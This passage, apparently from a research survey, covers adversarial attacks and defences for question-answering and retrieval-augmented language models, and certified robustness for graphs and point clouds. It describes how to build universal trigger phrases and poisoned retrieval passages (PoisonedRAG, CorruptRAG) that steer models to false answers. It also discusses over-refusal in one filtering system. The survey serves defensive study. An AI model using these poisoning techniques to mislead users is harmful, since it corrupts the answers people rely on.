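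AddSent often swaps a word for its opposite, and word representations learned from context are poor at telling opposites apart. Wang and Bansal therefore marked each word in the question and passage to show whether the other text contained a synonym or an opposite of it. With adversarial training, the marks raised the AddSent score from 77.0 to 78.9 and restored the score without an attack to 84.5. Without adversarial training, they added only about two points under AddSent, probably because a system rarely needs them to answer ordinary SQuAD questions.

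Under AddSent, 64% of this final system's errors were on questions it had also got wrong without the attack, and only a third of its wrong answers came from the added sentence. But AddSent's rules shaped the misleading sentences in all these tests, so the results don't show how the system would cope with other kinds of misleading text.

### Questions without an answer

In the original SQuAD, every passage contained the answer to its questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) changed this in *Know What You Don't Know* by introducing SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the passage doesn't answer. Paid workers wrote these questions so that the passage still contained something of the type the question asked for. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty,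 so the system should decline to answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically, using AddSent's word swaps. These were much easier to detect than the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Their best system scored 89.6 when they trained and tested it on SQuAD with the swapped questions added, and 67.6 when they used SQuAD 2.0 instead.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested whether this training also protects against misleading sentences. They trained three language models on either version of SQuAD and attacked them with sentences much like AddOneSent's, using only answerable questions. The table gives the models' F1 scores under attack.

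| Model | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | **69.6** |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | **75.1** |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | **75.8** |

At first the new training seemed to do harm. The models often rejected the added sentence as an answer, but then marked the question unanswerable instead of returning to the right answer. RoBERTa switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of the questions. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to decline, training on SQuAD 2.0 improved scores by 5 to 7 points, and by an average of 3 points under attack on five other question sets. Removing that option helps only where every question is known to have an answer, and it gives up the ability to recognize unanswerable questions, which SQuAD 2.0 was meant to teach.

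Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were also vulnerable to a new attack. Tran and colleagues turned the question into a statement with a wrong answer and put "not" in front of an adjective. For a question about which choice is typically left independent, the added sentence states that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". The F1 scores of the three models, which could again decline to answer, fell by 57 to 61 points. In roughly two thirds of the new failures, the model called the question unanswerable. It seems to check only the sentence most similar to the question, and to give up when that sentence doesn't answer it. Tran and colleagues reported no comparison with models trained on the original SQuAD, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the new training data.

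### Questions written to defeat a model

Another way to change the training data is to have people look for a system's weaknesses. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), paid workers read a passage, wrote a question, marked the correct answer and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model's answer had an F1 score above 40, the worker had to try again. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three models (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa). Workers beat BiDAF in 59% of attempts and RoBERTa in 44%.

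The resulting questions are harder to answer by matching words. The longest phrase a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa. The questions are also harder for people, who scored 78.5 on those BiDAF got wrong and 73.7 on those RoBERTa got wrong.

Training on questions that people had written to defeat one model also helped other models. RoBERTa scored 39.9 on questions it had failed after ordinary SQuAD training when it was trained on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, and 41.0 when it was trained on questions written against RoBERTa itself. BERT and RoBERTa also gained more than 20 points on part of DROP, another set of questions written to defeat a model. But these gains are on hard questions about ordinary passages, which is a different problem from handling a misleading sentence that someone has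 planted.

### Rewording the question

The defences so far all deal with overstability. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for the opposite weakness, oversensitivity. Their program rewords a question by translating it into another language and back, and keeps the versions that preserve the meaning but change the system's answer. It then searches for simple replacement rules that cause many such errors.

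One rule doubles the question mark. Asked "How long is the Rhine?", a reading system correctly answered "1,230 km", but asked "How long is the Rhine??", it answered "more than 1,050,000". This rule made 3% of the correct answers wrong (202 in all). Other rules, such as changing "What is" to "What's" or putting "So" in front of the question, made 1% or 2% wrong each. These rules do far less damage than AddSent, but ordinary users make such changes all the time.

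Some rules changed the meaning of the text, and experts accepted on average fewer than nine of the 20 rules proposed for a system that answers questions about pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained that system. The share of correct answers that the rules could turn wrong fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. For a film-review classifier, the equivalent share fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. They tested each retrained model on the same rules it had trained on, and they didn't retrain a reading system.

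### Trigger phrases that work on many passages

AddSent needs a new sentence for every question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a single phrase that works on any passage for a given type of question. The phrase contains an answer chosen by the attacker, such as "new york" for questions that ask where something happened.

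The search starts with the chosen answer surrounded by copies of the word "the". It uses gradients, averaged over many passages and questions, to estimate which replacement words would make the system most likely to return that answer. It then tries the best candidates, keeps those that work and repeats. The resulting phrases, such as "; : ' where new york may area where they", are barely English. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the search choosing each word separately.

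The search needs full access to one system, but anyone can then use the phrase on others. Wallace and colleagues computed the phrases on BiDAF. The table shows the percentage of the time each system returned exactly the chosen answer when the passage began with the phrase.

| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 14.2 | **49.7** | 20.6 |
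| Who | **48.3** | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | **44.0** | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | **46.7** | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions, for a shortened phrase tested on the ELMo version. The researchers found that phrase by querying that system as they removed words.

The phrases work largely because the systems look for an answer of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, such as "where?", the attack on BiDAF succeeded every time for three of the four question types and 96% of the time for "why". The rest of the question therefore gives some protection. An attacker can also swap in another answer without a new search. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" raised the success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%.

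### Rewriting the answer sentence and planting a rival

AddSent leaves the sentence with the real answer untouched, so a system can still find it by matching its words to the question. *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) attacks that sentence too. The researchers had found that BERT's F1 score fell by 16.7 points when they deleted the ordinary words that the answer sentence shared with the question. When they instead removed almost everything except those words and the answer, then shuffled what remained, BERT scored 2.9 points higher on the best ordering than on the original passage.

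Suppose, as an invented example, that the question is "Where did Tesla investigate X-rays?" and the passage states that "Tesla investigated X-rays in New York". TASA first replaces words the passage shares with the question with synonyms, giving "Tesla looked into X-rays in New York". It then adds a sentence at the end that keeps the original wording but changes the person and the answer, such as "Charlie investigated X-rays in Boston". At each step, TASA queries the system and keeps the versions that most reduce the probability of the correct answer, without human help.

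On SQuAD, TASA reduced F1 scores from 88.2 to 50.9 for BERT and from 94.0 to 65.5 for the larger SpanBERT. AddSent reduced them to 64.6 and 79.8. Both parts of TASA contributed, since BERT scored 67.7 when the attack left out the rival sentence and 70.9 when it left out the synonyms.

Some of this damage may not be genuine, because human judges found that the original answer was still correct in only 79% of TASA's passages. The judges probably misjudged some passages, since their figure was only 86% for T3, an attack that just adds a sentence to the original passage. The difference of about seven points is a better guide to how often TASA's synonyms spoil the answer.

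### A nearly closed gap in 2026

In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported that retraining had almost eliminated the effect of AddSent. They retrained ELECTRA-base and the smaller ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, and tried mixtures containing 10% to 50% AddSent examples. A 20% share worked best. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

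| Model | Training | No attack | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | Ordinary | 78.2 | 54.0 |
| ELECTRA-small | 20% AddSent | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| ELECTRA-base | Ordinary | 85.5 | 68.9 |
| ELECTRA-base | 20% AddSent | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| ELECTRA-base | Same, with extra negation training | 90.1 | 88.9 |
| ELECTRA-base | Same, with extra training on names and dates | **90.7** | **89.9** |

The two kinds of extra training address the most common patterns in ELECTRA-small's errors. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh linked 40.4% of the errors to negation and 29.9% to confusion between names, dates or places of the same type, with some overlap. For negation, they added passages with negated statements and gave examples containing negation three times the usual weight. For names and dates, a program picked out up to five rivals of the same type as the answer, and the training added the loss

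$$-\ln\frac{e^{S}}{e^{S}+\sum_i e^{S_i}}$$

where $S$ is the system's score for the correct answer and $S_i$ is its score for rival $i$. With a single rival, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the correct answer leads by 2.

Training on names and dates raised the score under AddSent by 1.5 points, three times as much as training on negation. AddSent swaps names and replaces words with their opposites but has no step that adds "not", so many of the errors counted under negation may have had another cause. The error counts also imply that ELECTRA-small answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the main results give 54%.

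A more serious reason to doubt the final gap of 0.84 points is that ELECTRA may have trained on some of the questions used to test it. The training mixture used 1,779 AddSent examples and 10,570 SQuAD questions. SQuAD's training set has 87,599 questions, while its development set, the source of AddSent's questions, has exactly 10,570. The paper doesn't describe keeping any test questions out of training. ELECTRA-base's score without an attack rose after retraining, which fits this suspicion, though ELECTRA-small's fell sharply. When Jia and Liang and Wang and Bansal retrained their systems, that score fell slightly. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also tested only on AddSent, where the misleading sentence always comes last, and BiDAF had looked robust on that same test after retraining.

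### How far the protection carried over

Training against one attack helped most when the next attack was similar. Training on AddSentDiverse raised scores by about 35 points on every variant of AddSent. Training without misleading sentences helped far less. Training on SQuAD 2.0 added 5 to 7 points, and only when the models had to answer. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5 points for RoBERTa on AddSent and AddOneSent from training that shifts the numbers representing each word, much as PGD shifts pixels. A refinement of this method added about one more point.

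Cao, Li and colleagues found that training BERT on TASA's passages also made it more robust to AddSent. But both attacks put their misleading sentence at the end of the passage, so BERT may have just learned to ignore the last sentence, like Jia and Liang's BiDAF. Testing BERT with the misleading sentence elsewhere in the passage would show whether it did.

There is less evidence about other kinds of attack, such as trigger phrases. Wallace and colleagues left defences against these to future work. A system trained to ignore sentences that resemble the question might still fail on a trigger, which only has to match the question's type. Training the system to ignore text in one position would not be enough either, because the "why" trigger was found by a search that placed it at the start of the passage, yet it worked slightly better at the end.

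## Language models reading misleading passages

AddSent could only add a sentence to a passage that someone had already chosen. Most question answering now uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program retrieves passages from a large collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, and a large language model writes an answer based on them. RAG lets the model use facts newer than its training data, but anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website can plant whole passages.

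The usual retriever consists of two neural networks, $f_Q$ for questions and $f_T$ for texts, which turn each input into a list of numbers. It scores every text $T_i$ in the collection against the question $Q$:

$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how alike the two lists are. The language model then receives the best-scoring texts, often five or ten.

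BiDAF and similar systems had to answer with a span of text from the passage. A language model can also decline to answer, or give an answer learned in training that contradicts the passages.

### What counts as the right answer

A model asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened might receive one passage with the correct year, 1932, alongside other text. That text might be irrelevant, such as a bread recipe. It might be related without answering the question, like AddSent's sentences or a passage about the Sydney Harbour Tunnel, which opened in 1992. Or it might give a false answer, such as 1934 for the bridge. All three differ from prompt injection, in which the planted text gives the model instructions instead of information.

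With the recipe or the tunnel, 1932 is still the only answer that the passages support, but with the false passage, they contradict each other. The bridge still opened in 1932, but the model has only the passages and its training to go by. If it always trusted its training, it would reject genuine corrections and news, which would defeat the purpose of retrieval and resemble over-robustness in graphs. If it always trusted the passages, an attacker could choose its answers. If it refused whenever sources disagreed, an attacker could stop it from answering by adding a single contradictory passage.

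Researchers disagree on how to score a model's answers to questions about misleading passages. Some count only the true answer as correct and others count only a refusal, so results from different studies are often not comparable.

### Irrelevant and related text

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their benchmark, published in January, combines eleven existing tests. Three involve answering questions from documents, three are hard reasoning problems, three measure social bias and the model's attitudes to itself, and two involve using software tools to help customers of a shop or an airline.

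Each of the 2,766 examples comes in four versions: unchanged, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores across the eleven tests.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **77.8** | **70.8** | **62.5** | 48.0 |
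| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | **50.2** |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard negatives lowered every model's average score the most, but these averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down. The paper's headline drop of 80% comes from the 8-billion-parameter model in the last row, whose score on the shop tasks fell to 0.8. The model's ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

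The damage also varied widely between tests. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 without a distractor, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a hard negative. On SealQA, another test of answering from documents, hard negatives lowered its score only from 65.6 to 64.0. Irrelevant text did more harm when the model had to use tools. A random chat history cut its score on the shop tasks from 74.8 to 40.0.

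Lee and colleagues also gave models a retriever, a calculator and multi-step planning. This raised scores on the unchanged examples but lowered them when distractors were present. The researchers suggest that the models relied too heavily on the tools' output and carried early mistakes into later steps.

### Training models to ignore distractors

The same team then tried to make three openly available models more resistant. They tested a prompt designed to help models find information in long inputs, fine-tuning on examples that contained distractors, and reinforcement learning with a reward whenever a second model judged the answer correct.

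A model rewarded only for its final answer can be right by luck or from memory, without having found the useful text. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward, called RARE, which the model earns if it copies or paraphrases the helpful information between two markers and this text matches the reference. The table gives average scores with hard negatives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
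|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | **33.4** | **25.6** | **44.4** |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped the two smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model's ordinary average rose from 26.8 to 42.4, not far below the 48.5 it had scored without distractors before training. The largest model gained less than three points. Fine-tuning made two of the three models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting skills they already had.

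The paper reports that RARE also improves scores when there are no distractors, so part of the gain may not come from resistance to them. The largest improvement it reports for Qwen3-4B, a 55% rise with random documents, seems to come from a calculation error. The eleven individual scores average 44.6, not the printed 55.5, which makes the rise 25%.

### Planting passages

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed passages that make a model give a false answer to one chosen question. In their example, the attacker wants the model to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. The attacker can add texts to the collection but can't read the rest of it or query the language model.

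A planted passage $P$ has to do two things: score highly with the retriever and mislead the language model once it gets there. Zou and colleagues built it from two parts joined end to end:

$$P=S\oplus I$$

The attacker first writes $I$, a text that leads a language model to the false answer when it is the only context. The attacker then puts a second text, $S$, in front of $I$ to get the passage retrieved. Retrievers look for text similar to the question, so an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question as $S$. An attacker with access to the retriever's parameters can refine $S$ using gradients.

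With five planted passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million texts, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But the system retrieved only five passages, so the planted ones could fill every place and leave the model with no conflicting evidence. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that such a test measures whether a model follows its sources, not whether it can choose between them.

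*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage per question. In one version, the passage is written to outweigh the correct ones by stating that many outdated sources give the correct answer but the latest data confirm the false one. This exploits the main reason for using retrieval, to replace old information with new.

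Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, re-tested both attacks on a newer model and then added many more correct passages to the collection. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions, alongside Korn's results. The studies used different samples of questions.

| Model | Attack | Setting | Success (%) |
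|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (2024 test) | PoisonedRAG | Original collection | 97 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2025 test) | PoisonedRAG | Original collection | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2025 test) | PoisonedRAG | Many more correct passages | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2025 test) | CorruptRAG | Original collection | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2025 test) | CorruptRAG | Many more correct passages | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini (2026 test) | CorruptRAG | Ordinary retrieval | 81.9 |
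| GPT-5-mini (2026 test) | CorruptRAG | Recursive language model | 24.4 |

Extra correct passages protect the system by taking places that planted passages would have filled and by giving the model more evidence against any that remain. An attacker can weaken this protection by picking a question that few sources cover. The model also matters. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested ten language models and found Claude clearly the most resistant, though none was safe.

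Korn used the same model throughout and changed only the system around it. The attacker planted one passage per question, and ordinary retrieval returned ten passages. Korn dropped 229 questions because the answer meant to be false could have been correct, and kept 921. The recursive language model, which did best, writes small programs to search a much larger set of texts on the topic and compare them. Its advantage may come partly from having access to more correct passages, as in the enlarged collections. Because Korn didn't adapt the attack to any of the systems, 24.4% may underestimate what an informed attacker could achieve.

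A system in which several copies of a model debate the passages did poorly for a different reason. It failed to answer 41.4% of questions even when nobody had planted misleading text, although Korn notes that differences from the original design may have contributed.

### One false claim against what the model knows

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested how easily a false claim overrides a model's own knowledge. They took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and used a language model to write a false sentence supporting each wrong option. They asked each question on its own, then again with one of these sentences. The model being tested received no correct passage, so it could only check the claim against what it had learned in training.

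The tests covered eleven configurations of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in February or March 2026. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, mostly by switching to the option the false sentence supported.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the claim's apparent source. The rate was 69.5% when the claim was presented as part of a guideline or clinical document, 65.2% when it was stated without a source, and 18.5% when it was presented as a patient's belief. The models therefore discounted patients' beliefs, but accepted unsupported statements almost as often as official ones.

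In another version, the prompt contained a true sentence supporting the correct option and a false one supporting each other option. Only 18.7% of the correct answers then became wrong, and average accuracy barely changed, at 70.5%. As with the enlarged collections, false claims did the most damage when nothing contradicted them.

Some of the failures may not be genuine. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions, and the original answer passed their check in 84.3% of cases. There is some doubt about the other 15.7%, but they are too few to explain a 51.5% failure rate.

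### Filtering passages and refusing to answer

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Zhou, Zou and colleagues told three models that the added medical text might be false, which lowered the attack's success rate by 10 to 14 points. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small versions of Qwen, Phi and Llama that were told to decline when unsure. Of the answers they gave from misleading passages, 59.6% repeated the planted name and 4.3% were correct. When given the right passage, the models answered 53% to 73% of these questions correctly, but this doesn't show that they knew the answers without it. Many of the failures may therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than knowledge that the misleading passage overrode.

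Other defences remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. TrustRAG combines such a filter with changes to how the model uses the remaining text. In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%, while RobustRAG, which has a provable guarantee, cut it to 31%. However, the planted passages were not designed to get past these defences. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that the reported success of passage filters often depends on how researchers built the test passages.

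*Sieve and Sage*, from September 2026, describes a system that uses two models. A small classifier, the Sieve, reads the question and all the retrieved passages and estimates the probability that any of them is misleading. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise, the passages go to the Sage, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to answer or to report that the evidence is missing. The researchers trained the Sieve only on passages in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one, yet it also detected passages that negated the answer or changed the subject.

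On medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for an earlier model trained to refuse. But it also answered slightly fewer of the questions that had good evidence (86% compared with 91%) and got fewer of those answers right (46% compared with 51%).

The paper's overall accuracy figure is less informative, because a refusal counts as correct whenever a misleading passage is present, even alongside a correct one. On the medical questions, the system scored 68.2%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by refusing every question, since refusal counted as correct in 375 of the 491 test cases.

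Refusing also doesn't give the user an answer, so the researchers tried to find the misleading passage by removing each of the five retrieved passages in turn and running the Sieve again. On 113 flagged questions from one dataset, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. It is unclear how well this method would work against a real attacker. If two passages contradict each other, removing either one ends the contradiction, so the Sieve needs some other clue to identify the false one. That clue may come from the remaining passages, but it may also come from the style of the artificial ones.

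Another approach filters the answer instead of the passages. It splits the answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a threshold set on earlier examples to reach a stated level of reliability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that this reliability doesn't hold when distractors appear, because the earlier examples no longer resemble the new ones.

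### Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

Several studies found that larger models resist misleading text less well, although they usually score higher on ordinary tests. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) left stray notes such as "output as JSON" in documents that models had to translate or edit. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66.0% of the tests, while the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports the same trend in Qwen3 when worked examples in the prompt follow a false rule. Among a selection of recent models in that test, the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 49.57%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.56%.

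Neither test measures whether a model believes a false passage. A model that is better at following instructions or picking up patterns from examples may also be more likely to follow wrong instructions or patterns. In Lee and colleagues' tests, which used ordinary text as distractors, hard negatives lowered the large models' scores by a smaller proportion than those of the three small models.

A model's generation may matter more than its size in resisting misleading text. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) put a false premise into questions about cities. Gemma 4 models scored at least 22.5 out of 30 for resisting it, while Gemma 3 models scored at most 4. With 12 billion parameters each, the Gemma 4 model scored about six times as high as the Gemma 3 model. Scores for older models are therefore a poor guide to current ones. Even the AddSent results that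 Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh published in 2026 are for ELECTRA, a much smaller model.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more vulnerable to misleading passages. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote longer reasoning and made more errors as distractors became more similar to the question. But confusing questions could cause both, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added irrelevant passages to 60 graduate economics problems and tested 38 models. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points on average, with no detectable difference between models that reason step by step and models that don't.

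Comparing the same model at two levels of reasoning is a fairer test. The table, from the medical study by Zhou, Zou and colleagues, shows how often, in per cent, a single false sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6 | **36.1** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6 | **39.9** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | **61.7** | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | **37.5** | 54.0 |

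More reasoning helped two models slightly and harmed the other two, one of them badly. Su and colleagues found a similar split within the Qwen3 family. Reasoning lowered the scores of dense models (those that use all their parameters for every word) with up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time.

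Access to further evidence made a much larger difference. On the hardest medical questions, a false sentence misled Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.5% of the time when it worked alone and 16.1% when it could search the web and check its sources. Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time with the same tools. However, this test put false claims only in the prompt, and an attacker who can plant passages online may also be able to plant them in search results.

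## Guarantees proved against changed links, points and passages

Many defences for graphs and point clouds withstood known attacks but failed against later ones. A certificate avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for every change within a set limit. Most certificates for graphs, point clouds and retrieved passages rely on voting. The defender makes many predictions, each from a part of the data or a random variation of it, and takes the most common answer. If each change can affect only a few votes, changes within the limit cannot overturn a large enough lead.

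### Counting votes

Suppose a defender sorts a graph's links into 100 separate sets and trains one model on each. For some node, 70 models vote for class A and 30 for class B, and ties go to A. Adding or deleting a link changes only one set, so at worst it moves one vote from A to B. After 20 changes the vote is at worst 50 to 50, and A still wins. A 21st change could make it 49 to 51. With $n_A$ votes for the winner and $n_B$ for the runner-up, the prediction withstands

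$$r=\Big\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

changes, or sometimes one fewer if ties go to the runner-up.

The proof holds however the models work, because it counts one vote as lost to the attacker for every changed link. But each link's set must depend only on that link. If the defender assigned links to sets in order, deleting one would move all the later ones into different sets. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, therefore choose each link's set by applying a hash function to the features of the two linked nodes. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. They assign the training nodes' labels to sets in the same way, which gives a guarantee against false labels too. Both guarantees assume that nobody has tampered with the features.

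### Why small parts of a graph are hard to learn from

Levine and Feizi introduced this method for images in 2021. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough for 1,000 sets of 50. With that many sets, the method has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels, meaning that its predictions for half the test images are correct and provably stay correct whichever 392 training labels an attacker changes. More sets allow stronger guarantees, since $k$ sets can withstand at most $k/2$ changes.

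Graphs have far fewer labels to divide among the sets. In the tests by Gosch, Chen and colleagues, Cora-ML had 843 training labels for seven classes, so each of the 80 sets got about ten. Even without an attack, the combined GCNs were close to 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 links into more than 50 sets leaves hardly any node with a neighbour within a set. The combined GCNs then do worse than a network that ignores links, which scored 74.0% on Cora-ML. That network's certified accuracy is also 74.0%, however many links an attacker changes, so a guarantee for a GNN is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher.

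Gosch, Chen and colleagues enlarge each set of labels or links with guesses. To add labels, they spread the known ones along the links by label propagation and keep the 50 most confident guesses per class. They then train a GNN on the enlarged set and add its most confident predictions as labels too. To add links, they train a GNN on the few links in the set and connect nodes that it confidently places in the same class. They may add up to 20 times as many links as the original graph had. A second GNN trained on this denser graph casts the vote. Each set's guesses use only the links or labels in that set, so a poisoned link or label can cause wrong guesses but still affects only one vote.

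In most tests, these additions restored accuracy to between 70% and 80% when there was no attack. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy was 66.5% when an attacker could falsify 5% of the labels and 36.2% at 10%. LabelCert, an exact method limited to 100 to 200 labels, certified 68.7% and 32.6% respectively. The 66.5% figure had a spread of 17.8 points between runs, so the two methods can't be ranked at 5%.

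The guarantee against changed links has less room to improve on the network that ignores links, which changed links cannot affect and which scored between 67.8% and 74.0% on the four citation graphs. With 800 sets, the method can certify a node's prediction against at most 400 link changes, and only when all 800 models agree on that node. Metattack's 5% budget allowed about 400 changes on Cora-ML. When an attacker may change both labels and links, the smaller graphs can supply only about ten sets, so the method gives almost no useful guarantee against even one change.

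Adding links also relies on homophily, the tendency of links to join nodes of the same class. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when 60% of links did so, and it worked well when more than 70% did. Finding links to add takes too much computation on a citation graph of 169,343 papers, although the label guarantee works there.

The true robustness may be higher than the certified figures. Gosch, Chen and colleagues computed a Meta-PGD attack on a single GCN and transferred it to their 800 models, where it did little damage. This is weak evidence, because the attack wasn't designed for a group of models, and the researchers know of no attack that was.

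Counting votes is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one false label always changes a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for class A, with ties going to A. Counting votes certifies the result against three false labels. But if changing any one of the eight votes takes at least 40 false labels, the attacker must change four votes and so needs at least 160. On CIFAR-10, ten sets analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more false labels, at the median, than 1,000 sets with plain vote counting. The main tests used a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks and covered only false labels. If the method could be extended to links, it might ease the shortage in graphs,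 since using fewer sets would leave more links in each.

### Voting over random variations

A defender can also vary the data at random instead of splitting it, which is called randomised smoothing. In an invented example with two classes, a model classifies many copies of a graph, each with a random 90% of its links deleted. A false link added by an attacker survives in a tenth of the copies. Six false links are all absent from $0.9^6\approx53\%$ of them, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the clean graph. If class A had 95% of the votes on the clean graph, it keeps at least $0.53\times0.95\approx50.5\%$ and still wins. With seven false links, the guarantee no longer holds.

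This method needs only one trained model, so the labels don't have to be divided among several, but the model has to work with very sparse graphs. The defender also has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Gosch, Chen and colleagues note that Lai and colleagues used smoothing in 2024 for a guarantee against injected nodes.

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, applied the idea to point clouds by classifying 10,000 random subsets of each cloud. Each subset has only 16 of the cloud's 2,048 points, so most subsets miss a small number of altered points. If an attacker changes $r$ of $n$ points, and each subset has $k$ points, the winner is safe as long as

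$$1-\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}<\frac{p_A-p_B}{2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the winner and runner-up. The left side is the chance that a subset contains an altered point. For 30 altered points it is about 21%, so the winner needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points.

On ModelNet40, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% when an attacker could move 30 points anywhere, while an attack reduced an undefended PointNet to 0%. The guarantee for each cloud has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. When the attacker could delete 50, 100 or 150 points, certified accuracy was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. DUP-Net had scored slightly higher, at 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7%, but against one particular deletion attack, whereas PointGuard's figures hold for every deletion attack of that size.

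### Splitting a point cloud

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (*PointCert*, 2023) removed the element of chance by using a hash of each point's coordinates to sort the points into separate sets. They split clouds of 10,000 points into 400 sets of about 25 and trained the classifier on such sets. Adding or deleting a point affects one set, but moving a point can affect two, because its new coordinates may put it in a different set. The same lead in votes therefore protects against only half as many moved points as added or deleted ones.

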